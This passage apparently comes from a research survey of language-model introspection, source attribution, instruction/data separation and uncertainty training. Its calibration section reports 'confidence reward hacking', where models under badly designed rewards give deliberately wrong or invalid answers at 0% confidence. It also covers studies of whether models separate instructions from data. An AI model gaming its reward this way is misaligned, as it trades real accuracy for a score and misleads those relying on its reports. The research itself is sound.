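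The second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, was closer to a test of knowledge. The prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example by stating that France's capital is Rome. The model had to predict how strongly its hidden states favoured each city, in three bands. Llama-3-70B and Gemma-3-27B were right 42% to 54% of the time. Classifiers given only the initial vectors for "France" and "Rome", without the misleading prompt, were right 50% to 57% of the time and beat the models in every comparison. This is probably because familiar names tend to have strong facts attached to them, so much of the answer can be predicted from the names alone.

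These controls show that the original tests did not require introspection, but not that the models lacked it. An arbitrary direction is harder to learn from a few examples than a meaningful one. Also, the classifiers in the second test could learn from up to 450 examples, while the models had 30 in the prompt.

### Reports of injected concepts

Steering can test models without the input text revealing the answer. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into them, then added a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to their activations on some trials but not others. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. They reported something unusual before writing any words that could have revealed the injection.

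In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into the hidden states before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of its own reply therefore depended on earlier hidden states as well as on the text. Lindsey stresses that models usually fail such tests and that the experiments do not directly show a model representing its own state.

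An injection also makes the hidden state unusual, and a model might be detecting only that. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding a third type of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not inject anything into its hidden states. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had matched the original pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they often reported injections in the new trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also largely passed the original test but failed the new one.

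This undermines the claim that these models specifically detect interventions on their hidden states. It is less damaging to Lindsey's definition, which a model can meet by detecting only that its state was unusual in the context. The Claude models also named some of the injected concepts, which detecting an unusual state would not explain. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on the version of Claude that Lindsey used, and they accept that developers could probably train models to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

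In some smaller models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, injections pushed the model towards answering "yes" whatever the question was, and this bias fully accounted for its apparent success at detecting them. In an open model with 32 billion parameters, however, injections shifted answers to unrelated control questions less than answers to questions about the injection, so bias alone could not explain the result.

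*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reduced the role of such a bias by asking models *where* in the text an injection had occurred, if anywhere. The visible text was the same each time, so models could locate the injection only from their hidden states. One intervention also provided evidence that models do not translate the disturbance directly into an answer. According to the study, detecting an anomaly may still be the first step.

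Next-token training alone does not seem to produce these reports reliably. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and models performed best in the assistant role they had learned in post-training. They conclude that post-training largely brings out the ability. Lindsey similarly found that, for some older Claude models, versions whose post-training discouraged refusals did better than other versions built on the same base model.

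In the review *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the injection experiments on a wide range of models and calls the results "fairly messy". Other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, including models' trained habit of denying mental states, which affects how they answer such questions. Shiller thinks this weakens the case for introspection but doesn't settle it. Only the companies that make the most promising models can run such tests on them, so Shiller says it is up to researchers there to show that their models are different. Even a clear success would not show that models can notice when they lack a fact, because that is a different task from noticing an injected concept.

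## Whether models keep track of where information came from

A user who asks when the obscure bridge opened may want to know whether the model's answer came from a document it trained on months earlier or from the current input, such as a web page pasted into the conversation. Ordinary training discards most information about training documents unless it helps to predict text. Information about the current input reaches the hidden states, but the model has to learn to act on it.

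### How training merges documents

Each batch of training text changes the model's parameters slightly, and the changes add up. If $\theta_0$ stands for the starting parameters, $g_i$ for the gradient from batch $i$ and $\eta$ for the learning rate, then after $T$ batches

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{i=1}^{T} g_i.$$

A sum doesn't record its terms, just as 12 could be 5 + 7 or 4 + 8.

Suppose an engineering register correctly says that a bridge opened in 1911, while a careless travel site says 1912. We can reduce the model to one number $z$, the score for 1911 minus the score for 1912, so that the probability of 1911 is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training on the register raises $z$ by $\eta(1-p)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and training on the travel site lowers it by $\eta p$. Neither change depends on how reliable the source is. At $p = 0.5$ the changes cancel, so a model that trains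 on both documents in one batch ends up with the same $z$ as a model that has seen neither. If two more sites copy the mistake, $z$ settles where $1-p = 3p$, which gives the correct year a probability of only 25%.

A real model also sees the words around the year. If the register's entries read differently from travel writing, the model can predict 1911 in the register's style and 1912 in travel writing, which cuts its average loss on the four documents from 0.562 to zero. Training therefore rewards linking each year to a kind of source, much as small Transformers learn to infer which process generated a sequence. It rewards naming the register after stating the year only if the training texts do so, and it favours 1911 in response to a user's plain question only if answers to similar questions in those texts tend to agree with registers.

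The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) notes that developers don't design current models to link outputs to source data. Researchers have tried to add this link by labelling training documents. A model can use a label placed before the text to predict what follows, but it has to learn to predict a label placed after the text.

### Learning which sources to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model learns more from a source that has been right before. They trained the base model Pythia-2.8B on questions and answers about famous people, with each name replaced by a random string. Separate "definitions" linked each string to a person, and each definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, while those with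 the unreliable tag never did.

The researchers then trained the model only on definitions of new strings. Afterwards it answered questions about those strings better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. Favouring one tag could not have reduced the loss at this stage, because the training data no longer contained questions that depended on the definitions.

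Even when the researchers made the tags uninformative, the model absorbed more from definitions that fitted the answers than from those that didn't. Informative tags let it extend this distinction to claims it couldn't check. But when the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied on them more than on whether a definition fitted the answers, so a wrong tag could mislead it.

When asked directly whom a new string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers can't explain this, but it suggests that the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag, so "trust" may be the wrong word for part of the effect.

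The model also seems to have kept no accessible record of the source. The tag affected how much the model learned from a definition, but linear probes could not recover the tag from the model's hidden states when it later processed a question about the defined string. The probes succeeded only when the researchers trained a model on definitions that put the string before the tag.

The direction of the parameter updates may explain this effect. After the first stage, updates from new definitions with the reliable tag were more similar in direction to updates from the matching questions and answers than updates from definitions without the tag were. Training on a reliably tagged definition would therefore also improve the answers. In the bridge example, training on the register would change later answers more than training on the travel site. The cause of this alignment is unclear, and because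 the experiment used artificial data, nobody knows how strongly web addresses or newspaper names have the same effect in ordinary training.

### Labelling documents by website

Labels can also affect how much a model remembers. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) trained models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of information about them each model stored. After 100 exposures to each fact, a model stored about one bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed in seven times as much "junk", biographies of 100 million other people, so many that the model rarely saw any of them twice. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times, but it stored only one-twentieth as much useful information.

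Adding one special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss of storage capacity to a factor of two. A model with 100 million parameters would store roughly 100 million bits without junk in its training data, 5 million with junk and no labels, and 50 million with junk and labelled biographies. The model learned that facts following the token came up again and so were worth storing, although the token itself didn't indicate that the biographies were useful.

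This experiment probably overstates the value of labels on real text. The useful and junk biographies had the same form, so without the label the model had almost no way to tell them apart. On the web, vocabulary and layout often identify a source anyway.

Gains on real text are smaller. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text. They put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text, and left the names out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. The model averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for a standard model trained without domain names. The standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

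Most of this ability therefore came from the text, and the labels added about one point. Replacing each domain name with a random string gave the same average, so the labels helped by showing which pages belonged together, not through the meaning of the names. Short topic descriptions written by another model did almost as well (56.6%), so the benefit isn't specific to information about sources.

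The model did learn what different sites are like. On a common-sense test, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Invented addresses suited to each test raised the labelled model's average by 0.5 points and the standard model's by 0.1. A model trained with labels can therefore change its answers to suit a named source, but this doesn't mean it can name the source of an answer.

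*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi et al., 2025) compared several labels in a model of similar size. The model needed 60 billion tokens to match standard training on 100 billion when each page was preceded by its full web address or a detailed quality score. A quality score with only three levels had no noticeable effect. Full addresses often summarise the page, so part of their benefit may come from revealing its topic.

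The label's position also mattered. Placing addresses before the text raised the average score from 46.7% to 47.7%, but placing them after it, where the model had to predict them, raised it only to 46.8%. Learning to identify a page's address evidently did little for the model's general knowledge, so developers who want citations can't expect to get them as a by-product of improving test scores.

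Training with labels can also make a model worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short passage, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments on artificial grammars. This is probably because learning the clues to a property improves a model's predictions less when a label already gives that property.

Labels should help most where different sources give different valid answers, as with "Who is the president?", where the answer depends on the country and the year. *MAPLE* (2026) tested location labels on news text and found that including them in training gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond that of supplying them with the question.

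### Citing a training document from memory

To cite the source of a fact, a model has to get from the fact to the document's identifier. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, using 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each fact appeared in only one document, and each document had its own identifier. They continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter base model on these documents, then used half of them to teach it to answer questions with citations and the other half to test it.

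When every sentence was followed by its document's identifier, the model ranked the correct document first for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. These identifiers contained fragments of surnames, which could have helped the model. With random eight-digit identifiers, the figure was still 39.8%, whereas random guessing would almost never succeed. The Transformer was unchanged and was still trained to predict the next token.

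Putting a single identifier at the start or end of each document worked poorly. When the identifier is at the end, the model learns to predict it from the whole document, but a question supplies only one fact. Having the model recite the rest of the document before citing it largely solved this problem. The training also had to include several copies of each document with its sentences in different orders. Repeating individual facts in other documents improved the answers but not the citations.

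These results contradict the strong form of Kelly's argument, that training cannot preserve a link between one claim and one text. They support a weaker form, because the link survived only when training repeated it. But putting an identifier after every sentence increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

Real documents are harder, since an answer may paraphrase a passage or combine several. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used document titles as identifiers and compared ways of teaching them to Qwen-2.5-7B. The simplest was to add the title after each passage. The most thorough added synthetic exercises in which the model answered questions about a named document or cited documents for stated facts. The table gives the share of citations that were correct:

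| Model and training | Wikipedia | Scientific papers | New fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, taught only the citation format | 20.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Qwen, titles after passages | 24.1% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen, citation exercises | 30.9% | 32.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4.1, shown three examples | 23.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |

Most of the 30.9% in the Wikipedia column was already present before any special training on sources, partly because the model had memorised many Wikipedia titles and partly because the title is often just the name of the thing in question. For scientific papers, nearly all of the ability to name the source came from the exercises. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 93% for accuracy on questions about the papers but cited none of the papers correctly. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4.1, which had to write the title unaided, while the Qwen models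 could choose only from a list of real titles.

Huang and colleagues also tested memorising a title separately from being able to use it. Repeating the fictional documents with their titles raised the model's accuracy at naming a document from its full text from 27.0% to 74.6%, but its accuracy at naming the source of its own answers fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. A model that can name a document when shown the full text may therefore still be unable to cite it when answering a user's question. With the exercises, the two accuracies were 95.2% and 54.2%.

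Guessing from the topic explains only part of the success. Citations were correct 55.9% of the time for the fictional documents whose titles most resembled the question and answer, and still 40.0% of the time when hundreds of other titles were a closer match. The exercises needed about seven times as much text as the original documents, which would take a lot of compute for a whole training corpus.

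Models can cite a broad collection much more easily than a single document, but the results are harder to interpret. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught models with 8 billion parameters to tag each answer with its source dataset. The models chose the right tag about 96% of the time from five datasets, on subjects such as medical advice and fictional authors. But a separate classifier with one billion parameters reached about 98%, so the subject matter alone may have been enough to identify the dataset.

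Mo and colleagues made the test harder by having the models answer some questions with a single letter. The models still chose the right tag most of the time, while the outside methods mostly failed. The researchers take this as proof that the models had stored the link to the source. But the models had also read the question, which still revealed the subject. A fairer test would use datasets that cover the same subject but contain different facts.

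A user might be satisfied with knowing only whether the training text covered a question. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked OLMo 2 models, whose training text is public, to judge their own multiple-choice answers. The largest model's judgements were 80% to 84% accurate on questions drawn from its training text, but only 53% to 55% on questions about later events.

This experiment gives little evidence that the model could tell covered questions from uncovered ones. Its accuracy is a simpler explanation for the results than self-knowledge that stops where the training text does. The model answered 80% to 83% of the covered questions correctly, so approving every answer would have scored about the same as its actual judgements. It answered 44% of the questions about later events correctly, so rejecting every answer would have scored 56%, slightly better than its judgements did. The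 researchers had also made the later set harder by removing questions that any of the models could answer without seeing the options.

### Tracking who wrote each part of the input

The source of text in the current input is, in principle, still visible to the model. Chat systems combine the developer's instructions, the user's messages, retrieved documents and the model's earlier replies into one sequence of tokens. The chat template marks the start of each part with special tokens, but a Transformer processes these like any other token, and the architecture does not label the words that follow with a role. "Paris" starts with the same vector whether a user typed it or a document contained it, so attention has to bring in information about the source from the marker.

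Training therefore has to teach the model what the markers mean. Next-token training presumably helps, since a speaker's name in a script or interview affects what comes next. Post-training then teaches the particular markers and how to treat each role. The ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found shows that models respond to roles, though in that case it made their confidence less accurate.

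Could a Transformer lose the difference between two roles altogether, by giving both versions of a prompt the same hidden state? Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never happens. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final hidden state at the last token of prompt $s$, in a model with parameters $\theta$. For two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, consider the squared distance

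$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2.$$

A standard Transformer's calculations are smooth enough that $h$ is an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, $x^2-1$ is zero only at 1 and −1, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of equaling either. Some parameters always separate the two prompts, for instance by making attention focus on the first token that differs. So $h$ isn't zero everywhere, and random starting parameters give the prompts different hidden states with probability one.

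Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that gradient descent preserves this property, because a training step can't map a region that has volume to a set that has none. The proof doesn't cover models with rounded parameters or certain activation functions, and someone could deliberately create a collision by giving two tokens the same vector. They also compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in the models they tested. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001.

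If two prompts differ only in their role markers, they should therefore lead to different hidden states. This doesn't imply that the model will treat the roles differently in practice, because the theorem also holds for an untrained network, which can't follow instructions. Suppose the two versions of a prompt differ by 0.001 in one number of the hidden state, and that number adds directly to the score of one of two equally likely tokens. The token's probability changes from 50% to 50.025%. The hidden state has kept the information about the role, but the model's behaviour is practically the same. The theorem also covers only the prompt, so it gives no reason to expect that a model's parameters identify its training documents.

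A fact is often both in the prompt and in the model's memory. Many studies make the two contradict each other and infer from the answer which one the model used. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this confuses where the information came from with how the model resolved the conflict. The paper tests what a model can already answer, then builds paired examples in which only the prompt or only the model's memory can supply the fact. The labels for training a probe therefore don't depend on which source the model tends to use when the two conflict.

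To measure whether models act on the difference between instructions and data, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, placed the same simple question in two positions. In one version it was part of the instructions, so the model should answer it. In the other it was part of a text that the model had to process, so the model should treat it as material and leave it unanswered. Their separation score is

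$$\frac{\text{questions answered only as instructions}}{\text{all questions answered as instructions}}.$$

If a model answers 80 of 100 questions when they are instructions, and also answers 48 of those 80 when they are data, its score is 32/80, or 40%. Readers need to consider the 80% alongside the score, because a model that follows few instructions can still score high.

None of the tested models reliably separated the two. Rewording the prompt or training the models further either brought little improvement or made them less useful. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models perform, but it shows that role markers don't guarantee the right behaviour even though the hidden states reflect them.

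In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) built the distinction between instructions and data into the token vectors. They left the vectors of instruction tokens unchanged and rotated those of data tokens by 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. If one pair in the vector for "Paris" is (0.6, 0.2) in an instruction, it becomes (−0.2, 0.6) in a document. The rotation adds no parameters and preserves the distances between data tokens, so words with similar meanings stay close together. Each token's vector encodes its role from the start, so attention doesn't have to retrieve the role from a marker that may be thousands of tokens away.

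After ordinary instruction training, models with this change separated instructions from data better than models trained the same way without it, with little loss of usefulness. This is good evidence for explicit structure, because the comparison models received the same text and still made less use of the distinction. But the surrounding software has to select which tokens to rotate, and the rotation marks only the difference between instructions and data. If the prompt contains ten documents, their tokens all get the same rotation, so the model still has to infer which document a claim came from.

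## Training models with an explicit signal for uncertainty

ASIDE's rotation helped models act on a distinction that ordinary role markers conveyed less well. If uncertainty also needs explicit structure, adding a token, reward or module for it should work better than using a larger model or sampling a base model's answers. But training could produce a gain either by giving the model information it lacked, as paired answers do, or by making information the base model already held easier to read. Testing on subjects outside the training data helps to separate these causes, because correct answers on one subject don't show which of the model's beliefs about another are false.

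### A token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added one token to a model's vocabulary and continued next-token training with a different target. Normally the target puts all the probability on the actual next token. In their method, if the model's top token is wrong, a share $\lambda$ of the target moves to the new token:

$$\lambda = \frac12\left(1 - \frac{p(\text{actual next token})}{p(\text{model's top token})}\right).$$

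For the model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.89 and "Sydney" 0.10, $\lambda$ is 0.44 if the text continues with "Sydney", so the target is 0.56 for "Sydney" and 0.44 for the new token. If the text continues with "Canberra", $\lambda$ is zero and an extra penalty reduces the probability the model gives the new token.

The new token's share of the target never exceeds the actual token's in any single example, but the new token can still become the most likely prediction. Suppose a model can't tell a hundred obscure people apart. The right answer is different for each person, but the new token can receive up to half of the target in every example.

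The researchers intend $\lambda$ to grow with the model's uncertainty, but it measures how far the actual token's probability falls below the top token's. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays, every date ties for the top and $\lambda$ is zero, even though the model clearly doesn't know the birthday. The formula also responds to chance. If a tenth of writers do continue with "Sydney", some of the target still moves to the new token when "Sydney" appears, even if the model predicts these odds perfectly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may not suit every token, and suggest limiting it to tokens such as names.

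They trained Mistral 7B this way on about a billion tokens of ordinary text, without any labelled questions. They then compared it with the original model, both alone and with two ways of deciding when to abstain. One was a minimum probability for the first token of the answer. The other sampled several answers and abstained unless more than half had similar meanings. These are the results per 100 questions, with wrong answers calculated from the published precision and recall:

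| Method | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, wrong | PopQA, right | PopQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, always answering | 52.0 | 48.0 | 35.5 | 64.5 |
| Minimum token probability | 41.1 | 17.3 | 20.6 | 11.3 |
| Agreement among samples | 52.5 | 24.1 | 20.4 | 9.3 |
| "I don't know" token | 52.0 | 19.7 | 20.5 | 5.7 |

On TriviaQA, the new token removed more than half of the wrong answers without reducing the number of right ones. On PopQA, it removed over 90% of the wrong answers, but also 42% of the right ones. Training on the same text with the ordinary loss brought no similar improvement, so the extra text wasn't the cause.

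However, sampling the original model worked almost as well as the new token. On a combined score for precision and recall, the token led by only 0.3 to 1.7 points out of 100 across five question sets. Most of the information was therefore already in the original model's distribution of answers. After the initial training, the token provides this information in a single run, which saves computation on every question.

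The method also depends on starting with a good model. The share of questions answered correctly rose steadily with model size. In Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, training became unstable and predictions collapsed towards a uniform distribution. Use of the token did transfer from ordinary text to trivia questions, which is good evidence that the model hadn't merely memorized answers. But many errors survived even in Mistral 7B. In a sample of 200 failures, 68.5% were the same wrong answers the model had given before this training.

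### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning offers another way to add a signal, by rewarding the confidence a model states. Under the usual reward for correctness alone, stated confidence makes no difference. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from that reward. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

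$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

A wrong answer therefore earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.16 at 40%. The last column assumes that the answer has a 40% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stating 40% is best. In general, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average if the model states its confidence accurately. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

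Some combinations of rewards lack this property. If the Brier penalty counts double, the 40% answer gets an average reward of −0.08 even with accurate confidence. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence gets a higher reward, zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They prove general conditions for avoiding it, and report that models trained with unsuitable rewards selectively engage in this hacking on practical datasets.

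Damani and colleagues produced an extreme case in a guessing game with five options. When they replaced the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, which made its calibration perfect but its accuracy zero. With the Brier penalty, it gave valid guesses and was right 34.4% of the time. The logarithmic penalty did not cause this problem on ordinary questions, so the problem depends on the task.

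For the main experiment, they trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar sets covering facts, science, mathematics and common sense. One comparison model had only the correctness reward. Another added a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to judge that model's answers:

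| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar sets, accuracy | Unfamiliar sets, calibration error | Unfamiliar sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

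The confidence reward barely lowered accuracy on HotpotQA and gave the best results on unfamiliar questions. It also made replies longer, because the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. Replies to HotpotQA questions averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 under the correctness reward. Leaving out the analysis cut this to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09.

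An average calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge, and the error varied widely between datasets. It was 0.06 on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, where the model got only 12% of the questions right, it was 0.34, which fits an average stated confidence of about 46%. On CommonsenseQA, the model trained with the confidence reward had an error of 0.30, compared with 0.09 for the model trained only for correctness. The correctness-only model had the lower error because it expressed near-certainty about everything and happened to be right 91% of the time. But the confidence reward gave an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.50, so the model's confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

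The model probably learned partly to detect missing evidence. Its AUROC was 0.80 on HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed, but 0.69 when all the necessary paragraphs were present. SimpleQA supplies no paragraphs, so the model has to judge its own memory, and its AUROC fell to 0.60.

The reward clearly teaches a model to state its confidence more accurately, but the results don't establish that it teaches the model much more about which answers are wrong. On standard HotpotQA, the answer-token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness were far too high to use as percentages, but they ranked the answers slightly better than the confidence trained with the new reward (AUROC 0.72 against 0.69). On the unfamiliar sets, the trained confidence did better (0.68 against 0.60). The study doesn't compare the trained confidence with agreement among the base model's samples, which is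 often well calibrated.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that the confidences models write as numbers cluster on a few values that right and wrong answers share, even after calibration training. Damani and colleagues had earlier reported a wide spread of values on HotpotQA, so the problem may depend on the model and task. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that a reward alone may not fix this clustering, because reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model produces, and a model that nearly always writes "95%" rarely produces a better one.

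Three papers propose different remedies. *On the Pitfalls* adds supervised training on a balanced range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* replaces the written number with a numerical output that training can adjust directly, and reports better accuracy and calibration on mathematics and code than the other methods it compared. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps written confidence but also has the model output its confidence in its reasoning.

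### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Researchers can also train a numerical output directly on an answer key, without reinforcement learning. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten open-weight models. Each model saw multiple-choice questions on science, medicine or arithmetic and had to predict its accuracy before answering, with accuracy defined as the probability that the original model gave to the right option. The researchers trained an added output and a small set of adjustable parameters to make this prediction, then tested the models on topics left out of training.

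Before training, the percentages the models wrote had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the added output had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Some of this improvement may come from switching from a written percentage to a numerical output.

The researchers then asked what the output had learned to track. Besides accuracy, they measured **output consistency**, which is high when a model concentrates its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right. With $M$ options and an answer distribution of entropy $H$, it is

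$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}.$$

For a question with four options, the two measures can be very different:

| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each other | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each other | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% on every option | 0.25 | 0 |

On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the trained output correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99 for Qwen3.5-9B) than with consistency (0.84). On medical topics outside the training set, its correlation was stronger with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when tested on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the output tended to follow consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data.

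This makes the output unreliable for errors that a model makes confidently and repeatedly. A model that has learned a common misconception may assign 97% probability to the wrong option, just as it would to a correct fact, and consistency is 0.88 in both cases. An answer key can teach the model that particular beliefs are false, but only on the topics the key covers. On other topics, the best general rule the model has learned is that concentrated answers are usually right. In the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B's output was often high for questions it reliably got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

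On questions similar to the training data, this method adds information because the model learns from the answer key where it tends to fail. On unfamiliar questions, the output mostly reflects how concentrated the model's own answers are, which anyone with access to the option probabilities can calculate without training. Two other results fit this interpretation. The output learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later. When the researchers attached the output to the middle of the network instead of the end, it still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy.

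Yax and colleagues may be too pessimistic in suggesting that highly consistent errors may be impossible to detect from inside a model. Gekhman and colleagues found questions on which a probe ranked the right answer first even though all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so some of the information may be in the model even if this kind of training doesn't bring it out. Yax and colleagues also tested only fairly small models on multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, and larger models that reason before answering could behave differently.

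The method's practical demands are modest, but the largest training sets had about 100,000 labelled questions. The model also cannot answer while the added parameters are active, so a system would need one run to predict the model's accuracy and another to answer.

### Uncertainty over weights and added modules

A model's parameters, or weights, also provide information about its uncertainty. Many settings of the weights can fit the training data about equally well. If those settings give different answers to a question, the data don't determine the answer. An ensemble compares the predictions of several trained models, while methods that need less compute try to get a similar spread of predictions from one.

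Epistemic neural networks, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2021, add a small module to a base model. The module receives a random input along with the question. Ideally, the prediction for a fair coin stays at 50% whatever the random input, while the prediction for the unknown bridge moves towards 1911 for some random inputs and 1912 for others. Part of the module is a fixed random function. Training cancels this function's effect where there is data, so predictions still vary with the random input where data is scarce. This variation could in principle add information that a single run of the base model doesn't provide.

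Other modules keep an explicit count of evidence. *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (Huang, 2026) sends an input through a series of small networks, each of which adds evidence for the possible answers. Every answer starts with a count of 1, and the module measures its ignorance as the number of answers divided by the total count. For the bridge, with two possible years, this measure starts at 2/2, or 1. Eight units of evidence for 1911 reduce it to 2/10, or 0.2, and give that year a probability of 90%.

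Huang proves that the total evidence always grows, because each step can only add to it. This is a problem when sources contradict each other. If the module finds 49 units of evidence for each of the two years, its measure of ignorance falls to 0.02 while its prediction stays at 50%. Low ignorance would be right for a coin toss, where 50% is the true probability, but the bridge has only one opening year and the module still can't tell which it is. The design also builds on evidential deep learning, so it has the same problem that single outcomes don't teach a network how much evidence to report.

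Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, add no module and don't retrain the network. They look for the few directions in which changing the weights alters the loss most sharply. They then make random changes along those directions, run the network with each changed set of weights, and measure how much the predictions vary. The variance of the changes along direction $j$ is

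$$v_j = \frac{1}{\beta k_j + 1/v_0},$$

where $k_j$ is the curvature of the average loss in that direction, $v_0$ is the variance assumed before seeing the data, and $\beta$ sets how much the data counts.

In the standard Bayesian method, $\beta$ grows with the number of training examples. If $k_j$, $v_0$ and the noise variance are all 1, then $v_j$ is about 0.02 with 50 examples and 0.001 with 1,000. Edeling and Coveney instead keep $\beta$ fixed, so $v_j$ stays at 0.5. This reduces the computation needed. On a simple curve-fitting task, their method needed two directions for its 90% intervals to cover at least 90% of held-out points. The standard method needed 31 with 50 training examples and 43 with 1,000. For a network of about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete, three directions were enough with their method.

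These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers used coverage of the held-out points to decide when to stop adding directions. Those points also came from the same source as the training data, so the test didn't involve unfamiliar inputs. In the curve-fitting task, the intervals hardly changed when the training data grew twentyfold, which is strange for a measure of what a model has yet to learn. Edeling and Coveney accept that uncertainty normally shrinks with more data, and that their version measures something different from the standard one.

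Their closest test to a language model used a network with 1.6 million weights that writes molecules as strings of characters, predicting one token at a time, but isn't a Transformer. Of the original network's 10,000 strings, 8,692 represented valid molecules. With random changes along one, two and three directions, the number fell to 6,863, 5,279 and 4,435. The test measured how sensitive the network was to such changes, but not whether their effects could identify its mistakes.

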